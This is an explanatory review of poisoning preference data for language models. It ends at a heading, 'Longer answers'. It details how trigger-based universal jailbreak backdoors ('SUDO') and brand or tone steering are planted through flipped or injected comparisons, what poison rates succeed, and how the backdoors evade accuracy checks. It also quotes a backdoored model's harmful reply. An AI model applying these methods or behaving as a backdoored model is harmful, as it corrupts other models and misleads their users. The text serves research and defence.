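# How much poisoned preference data it takes to plant a behavior in a language model

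## How preference data train a model and how poison is counted

Preference poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data that teach a language model which answers people prefer. Companies that build chatbots collect comparisons, each with a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one, and train the model to write answers more like the preferred ones. Most labels are honest, but anyone who can contribute comparisons can add corrupted ones to make the finished model recommend a product, for example, or drop its safety rules when its input contains a secret phrase.

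An attack's poison budget is the smallest amount of corrupted comparison data it needs to work. Some researchers state it as a poison count (the number of corrupted items) and others as a poison rate (their share of some dataset). Published budgets range from a fraction of one percent to about five percent, partly because researchers divide by different datasets and test for different things.

### One comparison on its way through training

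A prompt might ask how to keep basil alive on a windowsill. Answer A advises watering whenever the top of the soil feels dry, and answer B advises watering once a month. A worker marks A as better.

Many poisoning experiments follow a recipe that OpenAI published with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors supplied example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained the model to reproduce them. This step does not use the basil comparison, but several poisoning experiments would use it here because they take the preferred answer from every comparison as an example to imitate.

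The next step trains a reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned model that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives A 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded labels look as probable as possible. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, that means minimizing

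$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons. Each comparison pulls on the gap between its two scores with a force equal to the probability that the reward model still gives to the opposite label. Suppose A already leads by two points. Another honest label for A widens the gap with a force of 0.12, while a false label for B narrows it with a force of 0.88, so it takes about seven honest labels to offset one false one. If 5% of the labels on comparisons like this one were false, the gap would settle near 2.9 points (the logarithm of 19), with A still well ahead. False labels scattered over honest data therefore tend to shrink a preference without reversing it. To reverse it, they have to outnumber the honest labels on comparisons that the model treats as alike. This is one reason why attackers mark their items with an unusual phrase: no honest comparison contains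 it.

The language model itself then trains against these scores, usually (in this recipe) with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, the model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

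$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the SFT model it started from. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ in the answers they would give, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. A false label on the basil question can thus affect the language model only through the reward model's scores, and a score can reinforce only an answer that the language model happens to write.

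Best-of-N sampling is a simpler substitute for PPO. For each prompt, the model writes N answers, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the developers fine-tune on the chosen answers as in SFT. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) drew 32 answers per prompt and repeated this process three times. When used for training, the method is often called rejection sampling. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ranks it among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, with no canonical implementation. Developers may apply it after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, or newer stages that reward verifiably correct answers.

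Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalized objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solve for $r$, subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels. The language model's own probabilities can then stand in for the reward, as $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the language model directly:

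$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As in the reward model, a comparison that contradicts the model's current ranking counts for more than one that confirms it. The constant $\beta$, which some papers call the temperature, sets how far the probabilities must move to express a given preference. A two-point gap in $\hat r$ multiplies the starting odds of A against B by $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta$ is 1 and nearly 500 million when it is 0.1. These are odds between whole answers, each of which has a tiny probability to begin with. With a low $\beta$, the comparisons, including corrupted ones, can move the model further from its starting point. The labels train the language model directly, with no stage in between.

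### Who can corrupt a comparison, and how

The obvious way to poison preference data is through the paid annotators who label it. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Anthropic had a looser arrangement for a dataset that many poisoning studies have since used. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. Anthropic vetted workers by the quality of their writing but did not filter them by the quality of their labels. When its researchers later checked a sample, they agreed with the workers on only about 63% of it. With that much honest disagreement, a few hundred false labels would be hard to spot.

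Developers also train on comparisons they did not collect. For example, the labels in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) come from Reddit votes. Baumgärtner and colleagues assume an attacker who adds comparisons to a public dataset like this but cannot control what developers do with it.

Preference data now also comes from ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only choose prompts and vote on the model's answers.

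These people differ in what they can do to a comparison. Label flipping means swapping which of two existing answers is marked as better, so that the answer recommending monthly watering of basil wins, with the text of both answers unchanged. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider an annotator with only this power the most realistic attacker, and they measure an attack by the number of flips it needs. Injection means adding a new comparison whose text the attacker wrote or edited, such as a basil answer that praises one brand of plant pot, marked as better than an answer that praises none. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, define the attacker's budget as the smallest number of added comparisons that brings the trained model within a set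 distance of the model the attacker wants.

Many realistic attackers fall between these two cases. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), a malicious annotator writes the prompt, receives two answers from the model and labels them falsely, but has no control over the PPO step. Injected comparisons can also be correctly labeled. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, the attacker makes imperceptible changes to the images, and the answer marked as better in each added comparison really is better.

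One hundred flipped labels are somewhat more poison than one hundred injected comparisons. At the two-point gap above, flipping an honest label removes a pull of 0.12 toward A and adds a pull of 0.88 toward B, a total change of exactly 1. The total is the same at any gap, which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves in general form for a simplified class of models under DPO. Injecting a comparison between the same answers adds only the 0.88, and that pull weakens as the model comes to favor B.

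### What attackers try to plant

Suppose a model answers normally unless the prompt contains the word "marigold", which makes it answer in rhyme. A word, phrase or pattern in the prompt that switches on a planted behavior is called a trigger. The trigger and the hidden behavior together are called a backdoor.

A universal backdoor is a trigger that unlocks unsafe answers on any prompt, including topics absent from the poison. For example, if the poisoned comparisons attach the trigger phrase only to questions about picking locks, a universal backdoor would also make the model help with other unsafe requests, such as forging a signature. A narrow backdoor would work only on questions about locks. Rando and Tramèr compare the universal kind to "sudo", the command that gives a Unix user an administrator's powers.

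Steering is a planted change in what the model writes or how it writes, such as naming a brand, taking a favorable or hostile tone toward a subject, or giving long answers. The plant-pot recommendation is an example. Steering needs no trigger, although an attacker may add one to hide the change.

### A percentage of what?

Bai and colleagues' core dataset holds about 42,000 comparisons on harmlessness and 44,000 on helpfulness. Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the harmlessness part, known as harmless-base. They give 212 items as 0.5% of it and 4,253 as 10%, which implies a total of about 42,500 and makes a 5% rate about 2,130 items. (In one place, the paper misprints the 0.5% as 0.05%.) The same 2,130 items would be about 2.5% of the whole core dataset and 1.3% of the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues gathered, including their later rounds.

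The SHP training set has 349,000 comparisons, so a 1% attack on it uses about 3,500 poisoned items, more than a 5% attack on harmless-base.

| Dataset | Size | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-base, comparisons | about 42,500 | 212 | 425 | 2,130 |
| SHP, comparisons | 349,000 | 1,745 | 3,490 | 17,450 |
| SHP, answers for SFT | about 39,000 | 195 | 390 | 1,950 |

The last row is included because the same poison can make up different shares of the data at different stages of one experiment. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected 3,500 comparisons into SHP, or 1%. SHP has many comparisons per prompt, but for SFT they kept only the most popular reply to each of the 39,000 prompts and added 2,000 poisoned answers, or 5.1%. Reporting only the 1% would omit the stage where the rate was five times as high. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the rate was higher in the comparisons, where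 2,000 injected comparisons made up 4.6%, than in the SFT examples, where 1,000 poisoned answers made up 2.3%.

A single labeling task can also produce several comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into all its pairs. This gives 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking, and reversing one ranking would corrupt all of them. Their 33,000 reward-model prompts therefore yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many answers contractors ranked for each prompt. Bai and colleagues' conversations contain about four comparisons each, so 212 corrupted comparisons could come from as few as 53 conversations.

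### When an attack counts as a success

Rando and Tramèr test the reward model first. They add the trigger to about 2,200 test prompts and record how often the reward model still scores the harmless answer above the harmful one. A clean reward model with 7 billion parameters does so 73% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and a lower rate means that the trigger makes the reward model prefer the harmful answer more often than not. To test the language model, they let it answer 224 prompts with and without the trigger, remove the trigger from the text, and have a reward model trained on clean data score the answers. The same attack requires poisoning 0.5% of the preference data according to the first test and 5% according to the second.

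Baumgärtner and colleagues measure steering by how often the model's top-scoring answer names the chosen company or group in the chosen tone. A second language model judges the tone, and it was right in about 90% of the 480 cases they checked by hand. They call an attack successful if the frequency rises over the rounds of Best-of-N and ends at 10% or more. When the aim is longer answers, as in earlier label-flipping work by Wang and colleagues that Baumgärtner and colleagues discuss, the measure is answer length.

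Other behaviors need a judge. Hillel and colleagues, who plant false facts and insecure code, use multiple-choice questions and open questions, and a language model marks the open answers as poisoned or not. Researchers can have a judge rate harmfulness in the same way. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the planted behavior appears, and it depends on the judge's threshold for counting the behavior as present.

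A 10% success rate means different things for different goals. An advertiser might be happy if one answer in ten named the product, but someone who needs a secret phrase to work on demand would consider that rate a failure. So poisoning 1% of the data to plant brand mentions isn't directly comparable to poisoning 5% to plant a universal backdoor, even after converting both percentages to counts.

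The amount of poison an experiment needs also depends on the attack it uses. Kusaka and colleagues prove, for an idealized reward model whose internal features stay fixed, that a set of label flips can often be replaced with a smaller set that yields the same reward model. The reduction is largest when the dataset is large relative to the number of features. An experiment that succeeds at 5% poison therefore gives an upper bound on the amount needed in its set-up, and a better-designed attack may need less.

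## The case that universal backdoors need about one poisoned comparison in twenty

The 5% figure for universal backdoors comes from one set of experiments by Rando and Tramèr, published in 2023 and presented at ICLR 2024. Poisoning 0.5% of the harmlessness comparisons badly damaged the reward model, but the language model trained against it stayed safe until the rate reached about 5%.

### An annotator with a secret word

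The attacker is an annotator in a pipeline like Anthropic's, where the same person writes the prompt and ranks the answers. The annotator wants a secret word, the trigger, to unlock harmful answers, and wants the model to stay safe without it so that nobody notices. The annotator ends each harmful request with the trigger (usually "SUDO") and marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as better. The model that writes these answers has had no safety training yet. The annotator cannot influence the PPO step directly, but Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotator's prompts there, so the trigger appears in that step too.

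Collecting new preference data would have cost too much, so they simulated the annotator on harmless-base. They took a random part of the dataset, added the trigger to the end of each prompt and swapped the labels. Each poisoned comparison replaces a clean one, so the dataset stays at about 42,500 comparisons at every poison rate.

The experiments used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model family that Meta released in 2023. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers from both the harmless and helpful halves of Anthropic's core data. These included the poisoned examples, so poisoning 5% of harmless-base poisoned about 2.5% of the SFT examples. The reward models and chat models both started from the resulting model and then trained on harmless-base.

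Rando and Tramèr left the poison in the SFT data for simplicity and say the attack works without it, but their 5% figure comes from runs with poison at every stage. This may matter because Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that poisoning the same dataset had almost no effect, even at 5%, when the SFT data were clean.

### How little the reward model needs

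The table shows the percentage of the time that each reward model scored the harmless answer above the harmful one. Every test prompt contained the trigger, except in the "clean prompts" column. In the last two columns, the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, or only the pairs whose answers differed most in harmfulness.

| Poison rate | Poison count | 7B, clean prompts | 7B | 13B | 7B, murder only | 7B, most harmful pairs |
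|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.3 | – | – |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| 3% | 1,275 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 29.5 | 30.2 | 29.0 |
| 4% | 1,700 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| 5% | 2,130 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 28.1 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 | – | 26.9 |

With 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%), the 7B model's accuracy on triggered prompts falls from 73.3% to 42.5%. At 5% it falls to 28.2%, and more poison lowers it only a little further. Accuracy on clean prompts stays at about 74% throughout, so the usual accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor. Six other triggers, ranging from a single character to a long invented word, gave similar results.

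At a poison rate of 0.5%, an accuracy of 42.5% means that the reward model favors the harmful answer in 57.5% of triggered comparisons, only slightly more than half. The trigger has mostly erased the preference for harmless answers. A complete reversal would turn 73.3% into 26.7%, and the 7B model comes close to that only at 5%. As the poison rate rises, the comparisons on which the reward model most strongly favored the harmless answer become the ones on which, with the trigger added, it most strongly favors the harmful one. So part of the tenfold difference between the two budgets comes from a lenient test at the first stage, which a reward model can fail while still giving the language model little incentive to write anything harmful.

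### What survives PPO

To test the full pipeline, Rando and Tramèr ran PPO with poisoned reward models and used a clean one to score the final models' answers. Adding "SUDO" to a prompt had no effect on models trained without poisoned data. With 1% or 4% of the data poisoned, the models still gave safe answers when the trigger was present. At 5%, the scores on triggered prompts dropped for both the 7B and the 13B model, and at 10% they dropped further.

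Some sample answers show the change between 4% and 5% poison. One test prompt asks which insects would ruin a friend's clothes. With the trigger, the 7B model answers "Please don't do this" at 4%, but at 5% it suggests aphids, a caterpillar or a moth. The 13B model at 5% suggests clothes moths. The 5% models still refuse or dodge some other triggered requests.

Rando and Tramèr looked at how scores on triggered prompts shifted and judged that the backdoor "emerges" at 5%. They did not set a success rate it had to reach, so their figure marks the point at which a backdoor becomes visible. An attacker who needed it to work on nearly every prompt might need more poisoned data.

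The same group used a much higher rate for a contest to find hidden triggers in five Llama-2 7B models. According to *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), they poisoned 25% of the data for each model, or about 10,500 comparisons, "to ensure strong backdoors". The models' answers had average harmlessness scores between 1.9 and 3.3 without the trigger and between −5.1 and −12.1 with it. Each model had a different trigger string, so the choice of string may affect the strength of the finished backdoor even though it made little difference to the reward models in the earlier study.

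Rando and Tramèr also found that scores on clean prompts held steady as poison increased, and they conclude that the backdoor would be hard to detect. The harmlessness score would not reveal it, but the answers were odd. At 10% poison, the 7B model replied to the sampled clean prompts with an ellipsis, which is harmless but useless. Even with no poison, the 7B model mostly replied "Sorry, what?" These prompts were all attempts to get harmful answers, so they do not show how the models handled ordinary questions, but a developer would probably have investigated such replies before releasing the model.

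### Why PPO is harder to poison

Rando and Tramèr's main explanation is that the attacker loses control of the answers. In SFT, the model learns to copy the attacker's preferred answer. In PPO, the model writes its own answers, and if it almost always refuses, the reward model has few harmful ones to reward, however highly it would score them. The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows the change further.

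A higher poisoning rate makes the reward model favor harmful answers to triggered prompts more strongly. It also puts the trigger in more PPO prompts, so the language model has more chances to give a harmful answer and get a high reward. The trigger appears in 5 of every 1,000 PPO prompts at a 0.5% rate and in 50 at a 5% rate. The other prompts train the model to be harmless, and that training can carry over to triggered prompts unless harmful answers to them are rewarded often enough.

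They also suggest that this kind of training resists malicious labels because it already has to cope with honest mistakes. The labels in harmless-base are certainly noisy. Agreement between workers and researchers was low, and Bai and colleagues report that in early versions of the task, workers got confused when they had to provoke harmful answers and pick the least harmful one at the same time. But noise tolerance is a weak explanation for the gap between the stages, because the resistance appears in PPO, which does not use the labels. The labels are used to train the reward model, and 212 corrupted ones were enough to damage it.

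The murder-only attack better supports the first explanation. At a 3% rate, it lowered the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts across all topics to 30.2%, so the reward model had generalized from murder to harmful requests in general. After PPO, the backdoor worked on prompts related to murder but had limited effect on other topics. The language model had seen the trigger only in conversations about murder, and the reward model's preference for harmful answers on all topics did not make up for that.

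### Is the backdoor really universal?

Rando and Tramèr conclude that when 5% of the comparisons are poisoned, the trigger works on prompts and topics that the model never saw in training. They attribute this to PPO. To check, they trained 7B models with SFT alone on the same poisoned data, at rates of 5% and 10%, and the trigger did not make answers to the test prompts more harmful.

This result may reflect the choice of poisoned examples more than a limit of SFT. Flipping a label in harmless-base makes the worse of two existing answers the one to copy, and that answer is often not very harmful. In one flipped pair that Sanderson and colleagues print, one answer claims not to know and the other remarks that the question is serious, so neither helps the person asking. When they instead replaced refusals in the SFT data with answers that fully complied, the trigger worked on more than 90%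 of new harmful questions before any preference training. SFT can therefore spread a backdoor to unseen prompts if the examples are harmful enough.

The experiment is good evidence that the trigger works on new prompts, but weaker evidence that it works on topics absent from the poison, because the test prompts come from the same collection as the training data and a random 5% of that collection covers its topics broadly. The murder-only attack comes closer to testing unseen topics, and its backdoor mostly stayed within its topic. That attack used a lower poisoning rate, though, and Rando and Tramèr did not report how a topic-limited backdoor behaves after PPO at 5% or 10%.

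### Cheaper poison

Restricting the poison to one topic lowered the number of poisoned comparisons needed from about 2,130 (5%) to 1,275 (3%). This makes sense if PPO needs a certain density of similar triggered prompts, since 1,275 prompts about murder are much denser within their topic than 2,130 prompts spread over all topics.

Choosing the most harmful pairs helped much less. Rando and Tramèr used a clean reward model to find the comparisons with the largest gap between the harmless and the harmful answer, and poisoned those first. A real annotator could not do this, so they call it an oracle attack. On the reward model, it did worse than random selection at 0.5% (49.1% against 42.5%) and better at 3% (29.0% against 38.2%), and made almost no difference at 5%. The gap at 3% may be a quirk of one training run, because the 13B model reached 29.5% at the same rate with randomly chosen pairs.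 (Choosing the right pairs matters more under DPO.)

The researchers also tested whether training only for safety makes models resistant by teaching them to refuse everything. In one run at a 3% poisoning rate, they trained for helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and the backdoor generalized no better. This run added thousands of clean comparisons, but it can't show whether extra clean data dilutes poison, because the ordinary attack had already failed at 3%.

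### Does the rate matter more than the number?

In most runs, Rando and Tramèr had PPO go through the prompts once. When they ran two passes (epochs) at 3% poison, the backdoor worked, but less well than after one pass at 5%. They take this as a sign that the poison rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts used in training.

The exposure counts initially support the claim that universal backdoors need about one poisoned comparison in twenty. A model trained for two passes at 3% poisoning was trained on about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with about 2,130 for a model trained for one pass at 5%, yet the 3% model had the weaker backdoor.

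But the two runs being compared differ in several ways. The second pass repeats the clean prompts too, so the model sees about 82,500 of them instead of 40,400. Clean prompts push it toward harmless answers, which might cancel some of the effect of the extra poison. The 1,275 triggered prompts in the second pass are also repeats, which may teach less than new ones. The two models also trained against different reward models. The reward model with 5% poison scored the harmful answer higher in 72% of triggered comparisons, while the one with 3% did so in only 62%. One would expect that difference alone to produce a weaker backdoor at 3%, whichever way of counting is right.

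The same ablation also gives a reason to doubt that the poisoning rate alone determines whether the backdoor works. At a rate of 3%, the backdoor failed after one training pass but succeeded after two, so something else made the difference, perhaps the number of triggered prompts or the longer training.

An experiment has to change the size of the dataset to separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned comparisons, for example by keeping 2,130 poisoned comparisons and doubling the clean ones. Rando and Tramèr never did this. In their main runs, 5% is always about 2,130 comparisons, so the results fit a threshold of one in twenty as well as a threshold of about two thousand.

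The claim that model size makes no difference rests on similarly narrow evidence. The 7B and 13B models became vulnerable at the same 5% poisoning rate, but the larger is less than twice the size of the smaller. To save computation, Rando and Tramèr used 7B reward models for all the PPO runs, so the 13B language model trained against a smaller reward model. The study does not show what happens when both grow.

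### How far the figure carries

Rando and Tramèr call a 5% rate likely impractical for a real attacker, but that depends on who labels the data. Anthropic's most active workers averaged 4% of the data each, so one of them could have come close to 5% by poisoning all of their own submissions. An outsider who contributes a few hundred comparisons to a large public dataset could not reach that rate.

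Several of the study's assumptions favor the attacker. It assumes no quality checks on the labels, so nobody notices that thousands of prompts end in the same strange word. Rando and Tramèr point out that harmful prompts alone would not give the attacker away, since red-teaming data should contain them. A simple count of unusual words might reveal the attack. Rando and Tramèr also mention that a developer could have one person write the prompts and another rank the answers, a safeguard Bai and colleagues did not use.

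The reuse of comparison prompts in PPO matters most. If the PPO prompts came from somewhere else, the trigger would never appear in PPO, and the reward model's hidden preference would have no effect on the language model. Bai and colleagues took PPO prompts from their comparisons but added others that a model had written. Extra prompts without the trigger would make it rarer in PPO than in the comparisons, so an attacker in the original pipeline might have needed to poison more than 5% of the comparisons to get the same effect.

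Other features of the set-up may have made the attack look harder than it is. Rando and Tramèr used prompts and answers that Anthropic had collected from its own models, so their simulated attacker could not write prompts tailored to the model under attack. They warn that results might differ with online data collection, in which a developer repeatedly gathers new comparisons on the latest version of the model. An annotator could then see how the current model answers triggered prompts and reward any harmful answer, which would restore some of the control that PPO takes away.

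The age of the models also matters. Rando and Tramèr used Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and describe their training process as brittle. It sometimes produced models that gave very short or endlessly repetitive answers, so they had to tune settings and add examples of bad text to the reward model's training data. They called for tests on larger models with better data. The 2026 experiments by Sanderson and colleagues use newer models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, but these have at most 8 billion parameters, and the preference data still come from harmless-base.

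### Without a separate reward model

If PPO is hard to poison because the attacker cannot write the model's answers, methods that train directly on labeled answers should be easier to poison. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied the attack to DPO and three related methods, compared the outcomes with the earlier results, and questioned the robustness of all four.

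The other three methods handle a poisoned comparison differently:

- Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. Once a triggered pair reaches that gap, training stops pushing it further.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad. A developer who splits ordinary comparisons for this purpose turns one flipped comparison into two mislabeled answers.
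- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines preference training with SFT and does without the reference model that limits drift in DPO.

In each case, the language model trains on the harmful answer that the attacker marks as better, without having to produce it first.

A later experiment suggests that the choice among these methods may matter less than the absence of PPO. Hilel and colleagues planted false facts with KTO, then repeated the attack with DPO, using 2,000 training items of which 10% were poisoned. The effects were comparable, and under DPO the planted content appeared in 5% of answers to open questions. They attribute the vulnerability to optimizing preferences relative to a reference model in general. Their attack has no trigger and targets particular facts, so it does not show how much poisoned data a universal backdoor would need under either method.

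## The case that steering what a model says takes a few per cent or less

Steering what a model says can require a much smaller change than a universal backdoor, which has to make the model act against its safety training. The goal can be something as minor as a favorable mention of a soft drink or a few extra sentences per answer. Published steering attacks corrupted between 0.3% and 10% of the preference comparisons. The lowest figures come from narrow targets or from tests of the reward model alone, but making answers longer took about as large a share of the data as a backdoor does.

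### Planting a name

Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model mention six names: Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. For each name they ran one attack that aimed for praise and one that aimed for criticism. They did this on SHP and on helpful-base, the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's core data, which made 24 attacks. None used a trigger, so the name had to turn up in answers to ordinary questions. (Planting a name is also one of the tests in *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark of how easily attackers can poison language models.)

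PaLM 2, a Google language model, wrote the poisoned answers. It took the answer that people had preferred and reworked it to mention the name in the wanted tone. For a question about facial wrinkles, for example, it kept the skincare advice and added that Coca Cola had been preventing thirst for more than 130 years. The attack then used these answers in three kinds of comparison:

- The poisoned answer beats the answer that people had rejected. This teaches the reward model to like the name. (2,000 comparisons on SHP, 1,000 on helpful-base.)
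- The poisoned answer beats a version that mentions the name in the opposite tone. (750 and 500.)
- The answer that people had rejected beats the version in the opposite tone, so that the wrong kind of mention scores worse than no mention. (750 and 500.)

The poisoned comparisons total 3,500 in SHP, or 1% of the dataset, and 2,000 in helpful-base, or 4.6%. The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion parameters) and the language model was FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion), both of which Google released in 2022.

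The poisoned reward models ranked ordinary answers as accurately as clean models did, at about 72% on both datasets, so a standard accuracy check would have missed the attack. The two differed when comparing a poisoned answer with the answer people had originally preferred, a pairing that never occurred in training. On helpful-base, clean models chose the poisoned answer 22% of the time and poisoned models chose it 88% of the time. On SHP, the rates were 65% and 90%. The clean models' rate on SHP is probably so high because the poisoned answers, written by PaLM 2, are compared there with Reddit comments.

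The reward models had mostly learned the name itself. When the researchers replaced it with a similar name, such as Coca Cola with Pepsi, the 88% fell to 64% and the 90% to 75%.

The next table shows what percentage of the finished language model's answers to test prompts mentioned the name in the intended tone.

| Name | Helpful-base, praise | Helpful-base, criticism | SHP, praise | SHP, criticism |
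|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa | 100.0 | 55.7 | 99.7 | 38.9 |
| Coca Cola | 99.9 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Pfizer | 99.9 | 0.6 | 99.5 | 18.4 |
| Planned Parenthood | 99.5 | 75.2 | 96.3 | 1.2 |
| Refugees | 99.7 | 1.9 | 33.9 | 16.4 |
| Shell | 99.9 | 52.2 | 93.4 | 3.0 |

Eighteen of the 24 attacks met the researchers' standard for success, a rising frequency that ends at 10% or more. Attacks planting praise succeeded in 11 of 12 cases, and those planting criticism in 7 of 12. Even without poisoning, reward models on helpful-base chose a critical mention over the original best answer less often than a favorable one (14% versus 31%). Poisoning raised both figures by about 65 points, so the gap remained.

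### From a few mentions to nearly all

The high percentages built up during Best-of-N training. After SFT, the model that the attackers wanted to praise Coca Cola did so in 7.9% of its answers on helpful-base. This rose to 55.5% after one round of Best-of-N, 97.4% after two and 99.9% after three.

If 7.9% of answers praise the drink, about 93% of prompts will produce at least one such answer in 32 draws, and a reward model that scores the name highly can select it. The next round then starts with a higher share of answers that praise the drink. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor had far fewer chances to be reinforced, because only about one PPO prompt in twenty contained the trigger and the model usually refused. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect PPO to be vulnerable to steering too, but they did not test this.

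They also report two thresholds that separated successful attacks from failed ones. The first is that the reward model had to prefer the poisoned answer to the original best answer at least 82.8% of the time. Below that level, every attack failed except the criticism of Coca Cola on helpful-base, which just passed the 10% mark with a reward-model preference of 71.4%. Attacks could also fail above the threshold. On SHP, the reward model preferred favorable Coca Cola answers 94% of the time, but only 6.1% of the finished model's answers praised the drink. One likely reason is that a mention has to beat one rival in the reward-model test but 31 in Best-of-N.

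The other threshold applies after SFT. Every attack succeeded if the model already mentioned the name in the wanted tone in more than 5.3% of its answers at that point. Six attacks also succeeded from lower starting points, including the one meant to make the model praise refugees on helpful-base, which went from 3.1% to 99.7%. Both thresholds come from 24 runs with one language model, and they may differ for other models or other numbers of draws.

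A clean reward model blocks much of the effect. The researchers used one to re-rank the poisoned language models' answers. After SFT or one round of Best-of-N, it picked few answers that mentioned the name, although such answers were available. It picked them often only when most of the answers contained the name. The researchers therefore suggest that developers take their SFT examples and reward-model comparisons from different sources.

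The successful attacks were also conspicuous, since a developer would soon notice a model that praises Coca Cola in nearly every answer, including answers about skin care. Baumgärtner and colleagues call this over-aggressive and suggest that an attacker might want mentions only on certain prompts, but they did not test this. An attacker could instead aim for a moderate frequency of mentions across all prompts, but there is little evidence in the table that the attack can be tuned to produce one.

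### Less than one percent, and a confound

The researchers chose the 1% rate and did not search for the smallest one that works, though they did train some reward models on less poison. On SHP they cut the poisoned comparisons from 3,500 to 2,000, or about 0.6%, and the average preference for poisoned answers over the original best answers fell from 90% to 79%. The preference was 85% for praise, which is above the 82.8% threshold, and 73% for criticism, which is below it. On helpful-base they cut the poisoned comparisons from 2,000 to 1,000, or 2.3%, and the average fell only from 88% to 86%.

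On helpful-base, however, the attacker lost control over tone with the smaller dose. With 2,000 comparisons, the reward model scored an ordinary good answer above one that mentioned the name in the wrong tone 79% of the time. With 1,000, it did so only 21% of the time, so it would reward an insult to Coca Cola almost as readily as a compliment.

Dropping the opposite-tone comparisons had a stronger version of the same effect. With only the 2,000 comparisons on SHP in which a poisoned answer beats a rejected one, the reward model preferred answers with the name 98% of the time, and tone had almost no effect on its preferences. So an attacker who wants the name mentioned in any tone could probably succeed by poisoning less than 1% of the data. No one ran the language-model stage at any of these reduced doses, so the reward-model results only hint at how it would go.

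The two datasets are a poor test of whether the number of poisoned comparisons or their share matters, because SHP was the larger dataset only when the reward model trained on them. At that stage it had about eight times as many comparisons as helpful-base, and similar numbers of poisoned ones (3,500 and 2,000) worked on both. In SFT, SHP supplied about 39,000 answers and helpful-base about 44,000, and Best-of-N used the same prompts again. SHP's poison rate in SFT was also higher (5.1% against 2.3%).

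The datasets also differ in content, with long Reddit answers in one and short chatbot replies in the other. The attack did slightly worse on SHP, with 8 successes out of 12 against 10 out of 12 on the other, despite using more poisoned comparisons. That is consistent with the poisoning rate mattering, but the other differences could explain it equally well.

### Longer answers

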